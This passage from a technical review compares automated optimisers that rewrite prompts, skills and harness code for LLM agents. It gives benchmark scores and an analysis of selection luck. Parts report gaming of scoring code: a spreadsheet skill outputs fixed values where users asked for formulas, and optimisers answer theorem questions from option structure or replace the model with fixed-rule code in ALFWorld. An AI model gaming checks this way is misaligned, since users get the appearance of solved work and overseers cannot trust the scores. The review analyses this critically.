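Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the new prompts. On 250 held-out mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent for DeepSeek and from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent for Qwen. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had their largest gain. DeepSeek's score fell by an insignificant 0.6 points, and GEPA returned the original prompt for Qwen.

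The two teams used different versions of HotpotQA, which probably explains much of this. Agrawal and colleagues' agents had to find the relevant articles, so a prompt could include a lot of useful guidance on writing queries. Giummarra and colleagues' models received ten paragraphs, including the two they needed, and already scored about 82 per cent with a one-line prompt. FlowBot's advantage from separating structure and prompts also shrank when the agent received its passages instead of searching for them.

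Even in mathematics, part of the gains came from how answers were formatted. DeepSeek's evolved prompt told it to output only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular format, so some answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. Qwen also seems to have solved more problems. Its longer prompt raised total tokens per answer by 63 per cent, although the answers arrived about 30 per cent sooner.

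GEPA did worse on longer tasks in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first group of tasks and to 195 after a second. Most of the added text was named lessons about individual tasks. Lessons from one group of tasks hurt performance on others, a problem called negative transfer. A variant of GEPA that could also edit the harness code never produced a valid version in the first phase.

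Some of GEPA's full validations are avoidable. The variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explore several parents and batches at once and run 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30. Between them, the variants had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

### SkillOpt

GEPA's proposer can replace an entire prompt at once, which risks losing advice that was already working. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) restricts the proposer much more tightly. It treats a skill file like a set of weights to train, and borrows several precautions from neural network training.

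The method needs a training set to learn from, a selection set for deciding which changes to keep and a test set for the final score. In each step, the agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. The proposer reads the traces in groups of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups. A group may reveal a habit, such as searching the wrong source, whereas a single failure tends to produce a fix for that case only. The proposer is therefore told to look for faults that several traces share and not to hard-code the values of a particular task.

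By default, the proposer cannot rewrite the file freely. It has to return edits that add, replace or delete a stated piece of text. For the database agent's skill on refunds, an edit in SkillOpt's format might be:

```json
{
  "op": "insert_after",
  "target": "## Refunds",
  "content": "Convert each refund at the exchange rate on the day of the sale."
}
```

Further model calls merge the proposals, remove duplicates and contradictions, and rank the rest, giving priority to edits that correct failures. The optimiser then applies only the top few, up to four per step at the start and two by the end. Yang and colleagues call this limit a "textual learning rate", after the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent, but the resemblance is loose because the limit restricts the number of edits and not their length. In one run, a single accepted update lengthened the skill for OfficeQA, a benchmark of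 questions about US Treasury documents, from 145 to 883 tokens.

The edited skill must then pass a validation gate, where the optimiser keeps it only if it scores strictly higher than the current skill on the selection set. If the database agent answers 34 of 50 selection questions correctly with either skill, the old one stays, even if the edit fixed three questions and broke three others. Most proposed edits fail at this point. The final skills for six benchmarks each came from one to four accepted updates.

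Rejected edits go into a buffer, with a note of how far each one lowered the score. The proposer sees the buffer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks; a run normally has four epochs), so it can avoid repeating them.

The last precaution is a slower update after each epoch from the second onwards. SkillOpt runs 20 tasks with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and again with the current one, then sorts the tasks into newly solved, newly failed, still failed and still solved. This comparison shows the proposer what recent edits have broken, which it can't tell from an ordinary step because that shows only what the current skill gets wrong. The proposer uses the comparison to write general guidance in a part of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. This guidance must also pass the gate.

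The proposer also keeps notes on which kinds of edit have helped. The inner agent never receives these notes, but the published algorithm adds them to the proposer's later prompts without testing them. Even this tightly controlled optimiser therefore changes a small part of its own configuration. Promptbreeder, a system from 2023, goes further and evolves the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts.

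### SkillOpt's results

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven models in direct chat, where the skill goes straight into the prompt. They also tested it with GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks in Codex and again in Claude Code, for a total of 52 combinations. SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all of them. The alternatives included no skill, a skill written by a human expert, a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt, TextGrad and GEPA, though they did not test every alternative in every setting.

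With GPT-5.5, automatically trained skills raised the average score by 23.5 points in direct chat, 24.8 in Codex and 19.1 in Claude Code, compared with using no skill. The direct-chat average rose from 58.8 to 82.3, which is about 8.6 points above the 73.7 reached with an expert's skill. GEPA averaged 73.4, about the same as the expert's skill.

More than half of SkillOpt's lead over the expert came from LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about theorems, where SkillOpt scored 66.9 and the expert 38.4. The learned skill's gain there came from a single accepted update. The skill's central rule is that, when a question asks for the strongest true statement, the model should rank the options by strength and prefer a stronger one that it can justify. That is reasonable advice, but it has more to do with how the questions are built than with mathematics.

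A similar rule in the spreadsheet skill requires the agent to calculate results and write them into the cells as fixed values, even when the request mentions a formula such as XLOOKUP, because the scoring code reads only the values. The rule helped raise GPT-5.5's score from 41.8 to 80.7. A user who wanted a formula would get numbers that do not update when the data change.

Yang and colleagues also moved finished skills to other models and harnesses without further training. In the table, an "own skill" is one that SkillOpt trained directly for the new setting. All the harness tests use GPT-5.5.

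| Move | Benchmark | No skill | Moved skill | Own skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 mini | Theorems | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 nano | Theorems | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code to Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
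| Codex to Claude Code | Theorems | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code to Codex | Theorems | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

Every transfer improved scores, but by very different amounts. The spreadsheet skill worked almost as well in the other harness, presumably because advice about workbook layout and the scoring code applies in both. The smallest model gained only 3 points from a transferred skill, compared with the 19 its own skill would have given it. Yang and colleagues also trained a skill on one set of olympiad problems, and it added between 1.3 and 3.7 points on another set.

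Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, emphasises that a small model with a trained skill can outperform a larger model without one. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64.3 with trained skills, while GPT-5.4 averaged 59.7 with none. Training skills for GPT-5.4 raised its average to about 72.4, so the larger model still scored higher when both had skills.

### Which of SkillOpt's precautions matter?

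The evidence is strongest for the slower update. When Yang and colleagues removed it together with the proposer's notes, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5 to 55.0, although scores on the other two benchmarks fell by less than two points. Removing the buffer of rejected edits lowered the spreadsheet score by 4.6 points and each of the other scores by about two.

The limit on edits looks less important. Removing it lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, but a limit of 16 edits did as well as a limit of four on spreadsheets, slightly better on SearchQA (answering questions from web snippets) and 8.8 points better on the theorem questions. Some of that 8.8-point lead may be noise, because a limit of four scored 56.5 on the theorem questions in one comparison and 61.3 in another. That gap is larger than any of the drops from removing the limit. These experiments did not include a version without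 the gate.

Independent tests suggest that the gate can let harmful edits through. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiment, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits for DeepSeek on HotpotQA, after the score on the selection set rose by 0.8 points. The edit was an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. The answers became longer, and the score on held-out questions fell by 6.2 points. For Qwen, the score rose by 15.6 points on the selection set but fell by 3.2 on held-out questions. When the optimiser makes many attempts on a small set of tasks, an edit can score higher by luck, so requiring a strictly higher score does not prevent this form of overfitting.

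SkillOpt did not repeat its record of 52 out of 52 in *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) either. *HERO* compared several optimisers on four code-writing benchmarks, using GPT-5, the same number of rollouts and three runs of each method. SkillOpt and GEPA both improved the original prompt on all four benchmarks, and each scored higher than the other on two. The only large difference between them was SkillOpt's 5.4-point lead in writing queries for graph databases. The paper's own method scored highest on all four. Lu and colleagues also counted how many tasks the accepted edits fixed and broke on a benchmark of ordinary database queries. SkillOpt fixed about two for each one it broke, and GEPA about one and a half, so SkillOpt's careful editing had some of the intended effect even though GEPA finished with the higher score there.

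### Leaving the method to the agent

SkillOpt and GEPA both prescribe when to gather evidence, how to write a change and when to keep it. A strong coding agent might manage without these instructions. In *AGL-SKILL* (November 2026), Tsui, Zhang and Yang gave general coding agents the code of a weaker agent, some training tasks and a budget of $5, $10 or $25, and asked them to raise the weaker agent's score cheaply. The coding agents were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and GitHub Copilot. The weaker agent always used GPT-5.4 mini. In a second condition, the coding agents also received a skill with advice on how to optimise.

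| Benchmark | SkillOpt, as published | Tsui and colleagues' starting agent | Optimised without advice | Optimised with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 47.5 | 27.7 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| OfficeQA | 48.8 | 32.2 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| SearchQA | 80.2 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| ALFWorld | 85.8 | 57.8 | 99.8 | 94.7 |
| Theorems | 32.8 | 26.1 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

The coding agents beat SkillOpt's published scores on all five benchmarks, and the advice made no consistent difference. Requiring the agents to work in two phases, use subagents or compare candidates in separate copies of the code did not consistently help either. The $25 runs scored only about three points higher on average than the $5 runs.

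But the comparison was uneven, because SkillOpt could edit only one text file, while the coding agents could also change the inner agent's tools and code. On spreadsheets, most of the coding agents added a step that tries again when a program fails, which no skill file can enforce. Tsui and colleagues also copied SkillOpt's scores from the original paper without rerunning it, and the two teams' inner agents had different starting scores.

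Two of the largest gains came from replacing some or all of the language model's calls with ordinary code. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, nearly every optimiser without advice replaced the model with a program that chooses each action by fixed rules, so the finished agents usually made no model calls. On the theorem questions, most optimisers wrote code that answered some questions from the structure of the answer options alone and called the model only for the rest. This fits the suspicion that SkillOpt's rule about strong statements also worked partly because of the question format. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions raise the score without making the agent better in general.

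*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) made a fairer comparison by allowing its optimiser, OEO, to edit only the skill and starting it from the same file and data as SkillOpt and GEPA. GPT-5.5 was the proposer for all three. In OEO it could inspect evidence, run the inner agent, revise the skill, return to an earlier version or stop, in any order. OEO won 12 of the 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one to GEPA by 0.2 points. In four tests, a single rewrite without trial runs always scored lower than OEO, and on the theorem questions it made the original skill worse. OEO's advantage therefore did not come only from what GPT-5.5 already knew about good skills.

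Each of Xue and Yang's scores comes from a single run. Their score of 50.0 for SkillOpt with GPT-5.5 on the theorem questions is oddly low, since Yang and colleagues originally reported 66.9. OEO scored 68.6, its biggest lead over SkillOpt. That lead would shrink from 18.6 points to 1.7 with the original SkillOpt figure, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

The result depended heavily on the proposer. With Qwen3.5-27B in that role, SkillOpt beat OEO by 9.7 points on the theorem questions and by 3.5 on SearchQA. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B produced no valid actions in OEO. It completed SkillOpt's fixed sequence, but the resulting skill for SearchQA was slightly worse than the original.

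The detailed recipe therefore still helps a mid-sized proposer, but there is little sign that the strongest models need it. In OEO, Xue and Yang still fixed the objective, the budget, the permitted actions and the scoring code, and kept the final test questions out of reach. Tsui and colleagues likewise scored the finished agents on tasks that the optimisers never saw. Both teams let their proposers decide which version to submit, a choice that GEPA and SkillOpt make by comparing validation scores.

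## How does a coding agent rewrite another agent's whole harness?

A coding agent can treat another agent's harness as a software project. It opens the files, searches the records of past runs, edits whatever seems to be at fault and tests the result. Because it edits code, it can change much more than a prompt or a skill, including when the other agent calls the model, what the tools return, what that agent remembers between steps and when it may stop. For example, it could make the database agent answer every question three times and report the majority answer, which no wording of the prompt can guarantee.

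A mistake in the code can also break the agent completely, so the optimisers in this section have to cope with versions that crash.

Two earlier systems searched over agent designs written as code. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), Hu, Lu and Clune had a model program new agents by drawing on earlier discoveries. AFlow, which *FlowBot* used for comparison, applies Monte Carlo tree search to workflows. Ursekar and colleagues point out that neither system treats agent design as an open-ended coding task for an agent. *HarnessFlow* later kept the tree search but had a general-purpose coding agent make the revisions.

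### Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues gave their proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a folder with a subfolder for each harness tried so far, containing its source code, scores and traces. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of this material, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer looks through it with command-line tools such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given word. The researchers estimate that earlier methods such as OPRO, TextGrad and GEPA give the proposer between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step.

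In each round, the proposer reads whatever it chooses, forms a theory about the failures and writes a few new harnesses. The system checks that each one has the right interface, runs the valid ones on the search tasks and stores the results. It has no rule for choosing which version to revise, so the proposer can build on any earlier harness or start afresh. After the last round, the system takes the harnesses on the Pareto front and scores them on separate test tasks, if there are any. For text classification, the front shows the trade-off between accuracy and the amount of text added to the prompt.

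In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, about half of them old source code and half traces. The search began from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-tuned harness that solved 64.4 per cent of the tasks at that stage. The first new version removed stray terminal markers from the text the model received, but it also added prompt instructions to clean up after the task. It scored 58.9 per cent. The second had a different code fix and the same new prompt, and scored 57.8 per cent.

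The proposer then noticed that both failed versions included the cleanup instructions, and concluded that these had made the agent delete files it still needed. It went back to the old prompt but kept some of the code fixes, and the score recovered to 63.3. Three more changes to the agent's loop and prompts also lowered the score. In the seventh round, the proposer left the loop unchanged and only added information before it started. Its new code ran one shell command to list the working folder, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory, and put the result in the first prompt. This was the best version so far.

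These are the proposer's own explanations and may be wrong about some failures. A one-point difference is also less than one task on this benchmark. Still, separating a code fix from the prompt change that came with it is good experimental practice, and the proposer could do it only because it could reread both failed versions.

The same idea would suit the database agent. The model sometimes overlooked the instruction to list the columns of each table, but a code edit can have the harness do the listing:

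```diff
+ def schema_snapshot():
+     try:
+         return "Tables and columns:\n" + list_columns(db, timeout=15)
+     except Exception:
+         return ""
+
  def first_prompt(question):
-     return SYSTEM_PROMPT + "\n" + question
+     return SYSTEM_PROMPT + "\n" + schema_snapshot() + "\n" + question
```

The model now receives the column names before it writes its first query. If the listing fails or takes longer than 15 seconds, the agent continues without it, as Lee and colleagues' version does. However, the listing for a database with hundreds of tables would fill the prompt. It would also include `orders_old`, so the model might query a table that its memory file describes as out of date.

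### What Meta-Harness achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the method on classification, mathematics and Terminal-Bench. The scores are percentages. For classification, the baseline is the model without examples; for mathematics, the model without retrieved examples; and for Terminal-Bench, Terminus-KIRA.

| Tasks | Model | Baseline | Best other harness | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
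| Olympiad-level mathematics | Average of five | 34.1 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The gain is clearest in classification. The best hand-designed harness for this task was ACE, which builds up notes from the examples it has seen. The harness from the search lists every possible label, adds one relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of similar examples that have different labels. It used less than a quarter as many extra tokens as ACE. Most of the improvement came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 per cent. On a chemistry dataset, the new harness scored 14 per cent and ACE 16. On nine datasets that the search had not used, the new harness averaged 73.1 per cent and ACE 70.2, so the improvement carried over to new data.

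For mathematics, the search produced a program that sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, then retrieves solved examples by a different rule for each. It beat standard retrieval with five examples by only 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues describe all five test models as held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. The other four gained about five points on average.

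The Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split into separate search and test sets, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the gain over Terminus-KIRA is about one and a half tasks. Another harness, ForgeCode, has a higher reported score, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the public code.

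They also tested whether the proposer needs raw traces. In the classification search, all three versions of the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses:

| Additional information | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

These accuracies were measured on the tasks used for the search, so the best scores are probably too high. The median is less likely to reflect luck, and it rose by 15 points with raw traces but hardly at all with summaries. With the same number of evaluations and the same proposer model, GEPA's best harness reached 40.2, below the 44.2 from independent attempts without search. GEPA's short reflections work well for prompts but seem to leave out too much when the target is a program.

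*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), which adapts harnesses so that cheaper models can do the work, also found detailed evidence of failures more useful than heavily summarised traces. Using the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash as the proposer instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro allowed more rounds of search, but the extra rounds didn't make up for its worse diagnoses. The proposer also needed a log of earlier edits, since without one it tended to rediscover similar fixes.

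### VeRO

Letting the proposer search a folder freely is convenient but makes optimisers hard to compare, because one may run more tests than another, overwrite a version that worked or look at the test answers. Ursekar and colleagues built VeRO to control these conditions while letting the coding agent choose its search strategy.

VeRO keeps the inner agent's harness in Git, a standard program for tracking changes to code. Every edit automatically creates a snapshot, so the proposer can compare versions and return to an earlier one. To test a change, the proposer names a snapshot and a set of tasks. VeRO loads that version with fixed versions of its supporting software, runs it, stores the scores and traces, and deducts the test from the budget. The proposer can read the stored results but cannot access the test tasks.

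The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the inner agent's model and ran each optimiser three times on five benchmarks. These results, in per cent, are for optimisers that used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Optimiser | GAIA | Retail | SimpleQA | GPQA | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 38 | 61 | 60 | 87 | 50 |
| GEPA | 21 | 38 | 66 | 58 | 86 | 54 |
| VeRO's agent, prompts and settings only | 11 | 42 | 69 | 60 | 88 | 54 |
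| VeRO's agent, whole harness | 26 | 55 | 73 | 64 | 86 | 61 |

GAIA consists of multi-step questions for a general assistant, Retail of customer-service requests to an online shop, and SimpleQA of short factual questions. Code edits helped on these three, where an agent can do better with better tools. GPQA and MATH test scientific and mathematical reasoning, and scores on them barely moved, even when the budget rose from two evaluations to 32. This suggests that the model's own ability was the limit, but that may not hold generally, since Giummarra and colleagues got gains in mathematics by rewriting prompts. The GAIA gain probably includes some luck, because GAIA had no test tasks apart from those used for selection.

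Although the optimisers could change the whole harness, they mostly edited prompts. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the changes made between consecutive evaluations. After the first of these stages, more than half included a prompt edit, and the changes became less varied. The researchers suggest that the optimisers went back to editing prompts when more ambitious edits brought no gain.

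Giving the optimiser more advice did not always help. For a minimal agent with four tools, the best instructions included a library of common agent designs. But an agent that already had six tools and a 140-line prompt improved most when the optimiser received very little guidance. One optimised version of the minimal agent gained almost 6 points on GAIA but lost about 18 on SimpleQA, because the optimiser had added an elaborate verification tool that interfered with answering simple questions.

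A smaller study on Terminal-Bench 2.0 again started from Terminus-KIRA, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5. The original harness solved 27 of the 89 tasks and crashed or timed out on 41. Two of the three optimisation runs found the same bug in the code that reads the model's tool calls, which had caused 11 of the crashes. One of these runs reduced crashes and timeouts to 27 but still solved only 27 tasks, because its other changes broke about as many tasks as it rescued. The most successful run did not fix the bug but solved 33 tasks, mainly by shortening the text that the model had to process. With only one run of each kind, the scores are weak evidence about which approach is better, but they show that fewer crashes do not guarantee more solved tasks.

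### Self-Harness

VeRO lets the proposer decide how to search, while Self-Harness gives it a fixed procedure and allows only small edits. In Self-Harness, the inner agent's own model proposes the edits, so Zhang and colleagues could not rely on a stronger model to interpret a folder of traces.

Each round begins with a step called weakness mining. The system runs the agent, collects its failures and gives each one three labels: what the scoring code rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and what general habit lay behind it. Two attempts might both fail because a required file is missing, but the agent could have deleted the file in one and never created it in the other. These failures need different edits, so the system groups failures only when all three labels match.

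The model then receives the main groups, a list of the parts it may edit, examples of behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits. It writes several proposals, each of which addresses one fault and changes only the necessary part of the harness. For each proposal, it notes the expected effect and what the change might break.

The last stage is regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The system runs each edited harness on two groups of tasks, one from which the proposer has seen failures and one hidden from it. An edit must not reduce the number of passes in either group and must raise it in at least one, so the system rejects an edit that gains five passes in one group and loses one in the other. It then merges all the edits that pass. Two of these edits can still interfere with each other, and the published algorithm adopts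 the merged harness before testing it.

The starting harness was deliberately bare. It used DeepAgent, a toolkit from the software company LangChain, with a short system prompt and basic tools for handling files and running shell commands. It had no skills or subagents, and its limit on repeated tool calls was switched off. The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in per cent, were:

| Model | Tasks shown to the proposer | Hidden tasks |
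|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |

The hidden tasks helped decide which edits to keep, so the right-hand column is not a clean final test. The percentages are consistent with two attempts at each of 21 hidden tasks, which would mean MiniMax went from 17 successes in 42 attempts to 26. Its gain was three times as large on the hidden tasks as on the tasks the proposer had studied, which is strange because the edits were based on the studied tasks. Selecting edits using a small, noisy set of tasks probably explains part of the difference.

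Luck cannot account for all the results. Zhang and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, and AppWorld, where an agent works across several simulated apps. All three models improved on both groups of tasks in both benchmarks. GLM-5's pass rate on AppWorld's 90 hidden tasks rose from 41.1 to 77.8 per cent after edits that made the agent retrieve complete information from the apps and report completion correctly.

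One of Qwen's edits uses code to deliver an instruction when the model needs it, instead of many steps earlier. In one task, the original agent wrote a required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. After a tool error, the new code adds a message telling the model to create any missing file immediately. The model could still ignore this message, but with the edited harness, the agent recreated the script, fixed it and checked the output.

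Self-Harness produced useful edits even though it gives its proposer organised descriptions of failures instead of raw logs, so Lee and colleagues' experiment does not show that all condensed evidence is useless. Labels tied to what the scoring code rejected may preserve more relevant detail than a general summary, though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Which models are best at optimising harnesses?

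Different papers use different starting harnesses, budgets and tasks, so their results do not show which model makes the best optimiser. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) fixed these conditions on four benchmarks and varied only the model and the coding harness it worked in. They tested five models in three coding harnesses each and ran every combination three times on each benchmark, for 180 runs in total. They kept the test tasks outside the optimiser's working environment.

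They scored each run by its normalised gain:

$$g = \frac{F(h^+) - F(h_0)}{1 - F(h_0)}$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting harness, $h^+$ is the one the optimiser submits, and both scores come from the test tasks. A gain of 1 would mean a perfect final score. If the database agent rose from 60 to 76 per cent on new questions, its gain would be 0.16 divided by 0.40, or 0.4. The table gives the average gains for optimisers working in mini-swe-agent, a coding harness shared by all five models:

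| Optimiser's model | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Opus 5 ranked clearly above the other four models across the two shared coding harnesses, and Terra ranked clearly below them. The results showed no clear order among Kimi K3, Sonnet 5 and Sol. Models did not consistently do better in their own company's coding harness. Among earlier Claude and GPT models, going back to November 2025, newer releases were generally better optimisers.

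One successful edit was on BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents. One question asked for the title of an episode from a 1980s series, about the capture of a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The original search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document, and the title appeared deep inside a fan's blog. The agent found the right series, ran out of turns and guessed "The Illusionist". Opus 5 rewrote the search tool so that each result also included the passage that best matched the query. The first search for this question then returned the title, "Illusion", and all three attempts succeeded. The edit also changed the prompt and allowed several queries at once, but the search results make it fairly clear that the added passage was the main cause of the improvement.

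Other changes made the agent do more work. In one OfficeQA run, Opus 5 had the agent research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, then tried four, five and six parallel attempts. Harnesses with higher gains used more tokens on three of the four benchmarks. *Doc2Harness* (2026) objects that such gains cannot be separated from the effect of more search at test time.

Optimisers that changed more lines and more kinds of component tended to make larger gains. Those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to do worse, but this correlation may partly reflect model strength. Opus 5, the stronger model, spent about 1 per cent of its actions reading results, and Terra spent about 6 per cent. The optimisers requested full traces in only seven of the 180 runs, and the short outcome they received for each task was often enough to locate a fault. Lee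 and colleagues' experiment, which seems to conflict with this pattern, is better evidence about whether traces help because it changed what the same proposer could read.

The starting harness also made a large difference. On GAIA, the average gain was 0.31 when starting from a stub that could not answer any questions, 0.16 from the open-source OpenCode agent and 0.02 from a working research agent. Terminal-Bench had the same pattern. Terra made the working research agent slightly worse on average. An optimiser can evidently build a decent harness from very little, but these models had trouble improving one that already worked well.

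### Does the new harness help a different model?

Ursekar and colleagues ran every final harness with two models that were not used in the search. On three benchmarks, each harness kept only part of its gain. Opus 5's best set of OfficeQA harnesses gained 0.67 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model used in the search, but 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 5's best Terminal-Bench harnesses gained 0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and almost nothing with either new model. GAIA was different because the stub failed with every model, so any working harness counted as an improvement.

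Some code edits address one model's habits. In the OfficeQA run with parallel research, Opus 5 added code to recover tool calls that DeepSeek had written into ordinary text, which does nothing for a model without that habit. In 24 of 356 tests, the harness scored zero because the new model's interface rejected its requests, for instance when they contained an unsupported setting. These results are evidence against the assumption, which Shah and Kathrotia's reading of the literature might suggest, that a change will carry over to a new model just because it is in code.

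Some harnesses carry over well to other models. In Ursekar and colleagues' earlier VeRO experiments, a Retail harness developed with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-4.1's score from 55 to 79 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59 to 81. But a GAIA harness from the same optimiser lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 26 to 21 per cent. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write good updates from the ability to benefit from them. For example, Opus 5 may write an excellent search tool, but a weak inner agent will benefit only if it sends the tool sensible queries.

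In *HarnessDev*, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to build harnesses from a minimal start and then improve them. The new harnesses were well behind mature human-built ones for coding and for search and research. They matched or beat the human-built harnesses chosen for comparison in writing and machine-learning experiments, though their costs varied widely. Further rounds of revision brought some gains, but these were unstable and only partly carried over to held-out tasks. The gains also depended strongly on which model ran the finished harness, so a company that switches its agent to a new model would need to test the harness again and might have to repeat the search for a better one.

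## How much of the measured improvement is real?

When an optimiser keeps the harness with the highest score, it selects for luck as well as quality, and the more versions it tries, the more luck tends to inflate the winning score.

Suppose the database agent has a 60 per cent chance of answering any question correctly and attempts 50 of them. The standard error of its score, a measure of how far a typical result falls from the true rate, is

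$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. Suppose also that the proposer writes 20 new harnesses and none of the changes makes any difference, so all 20 still have a true rate of 60 per cent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of these harnesses will score about

$$0.60 + 1.87 \times 0.069 \approx 0.73$$

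The agent seems to have gained 13 points, or six or seven right answers, although nothing about it has improved.

This calculation assumes that the 20 scores vary independently, but every version answers the same 50 questions, and some are easy or hopeless for all of them. If the agent always gets 20 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its true rate is still 60 per cent, but the standard error falls to 4.5 points and the amount by which luck inflates the top score falls to about 8 points.

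Usually some candidates really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the winner's score then overstates its quality. With independent errors it is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

where $s$ is the spread of the candidates' true quality, $e$ is the measurement error and $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ standard normal draws (1.87 for 20). If the database agent's candidates have a true spread of 5 points and an error of 7, the winner will score about 16 points above the average candidate. Only about a third of that lead is real.

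The company can remove the luck by running the winner on 50 new questions. Those questions had no influence on the choice, so in the example with 20 equal harnesses the expected score goes back to 60 per cent. The company also has to run the original harness on them, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Each new score still has a standard error of 7 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take 600 questions.

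### Luck in real optimisation runs

Hu and Tang measured how much selection scores overstate accuracy, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 selection questions, reused in every round, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA's validation scores also overstated the gain, by as much as 26 points with 16 validation questions.

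Most proposed rewrites in these runs made performance worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. When so few rewrites help, many of those that pass an acceptance rule do so by luck.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the database agent's current harness scored 73 per cent by luck, a better one with a true rate of 65 per cent will usually score lower and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found signs of it but could not tell how much progress it prevents.

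Stricter acceptance rules did not solve the problem. One rule chose the winner on half of the selection questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better on held-out questions than keeping whatever scored higher. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions did remove the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

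### Shortcuts and extra computing

Scores can also mislead for reasons other than luck. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a gain on the search tasks into parts by building two comparison harnesses. One is the original harness with as much computing as the evolved one uses, for example through several attempts and a majority vote. The other is the evolved harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. An AI agent finds these shortcuts and a person checks them.

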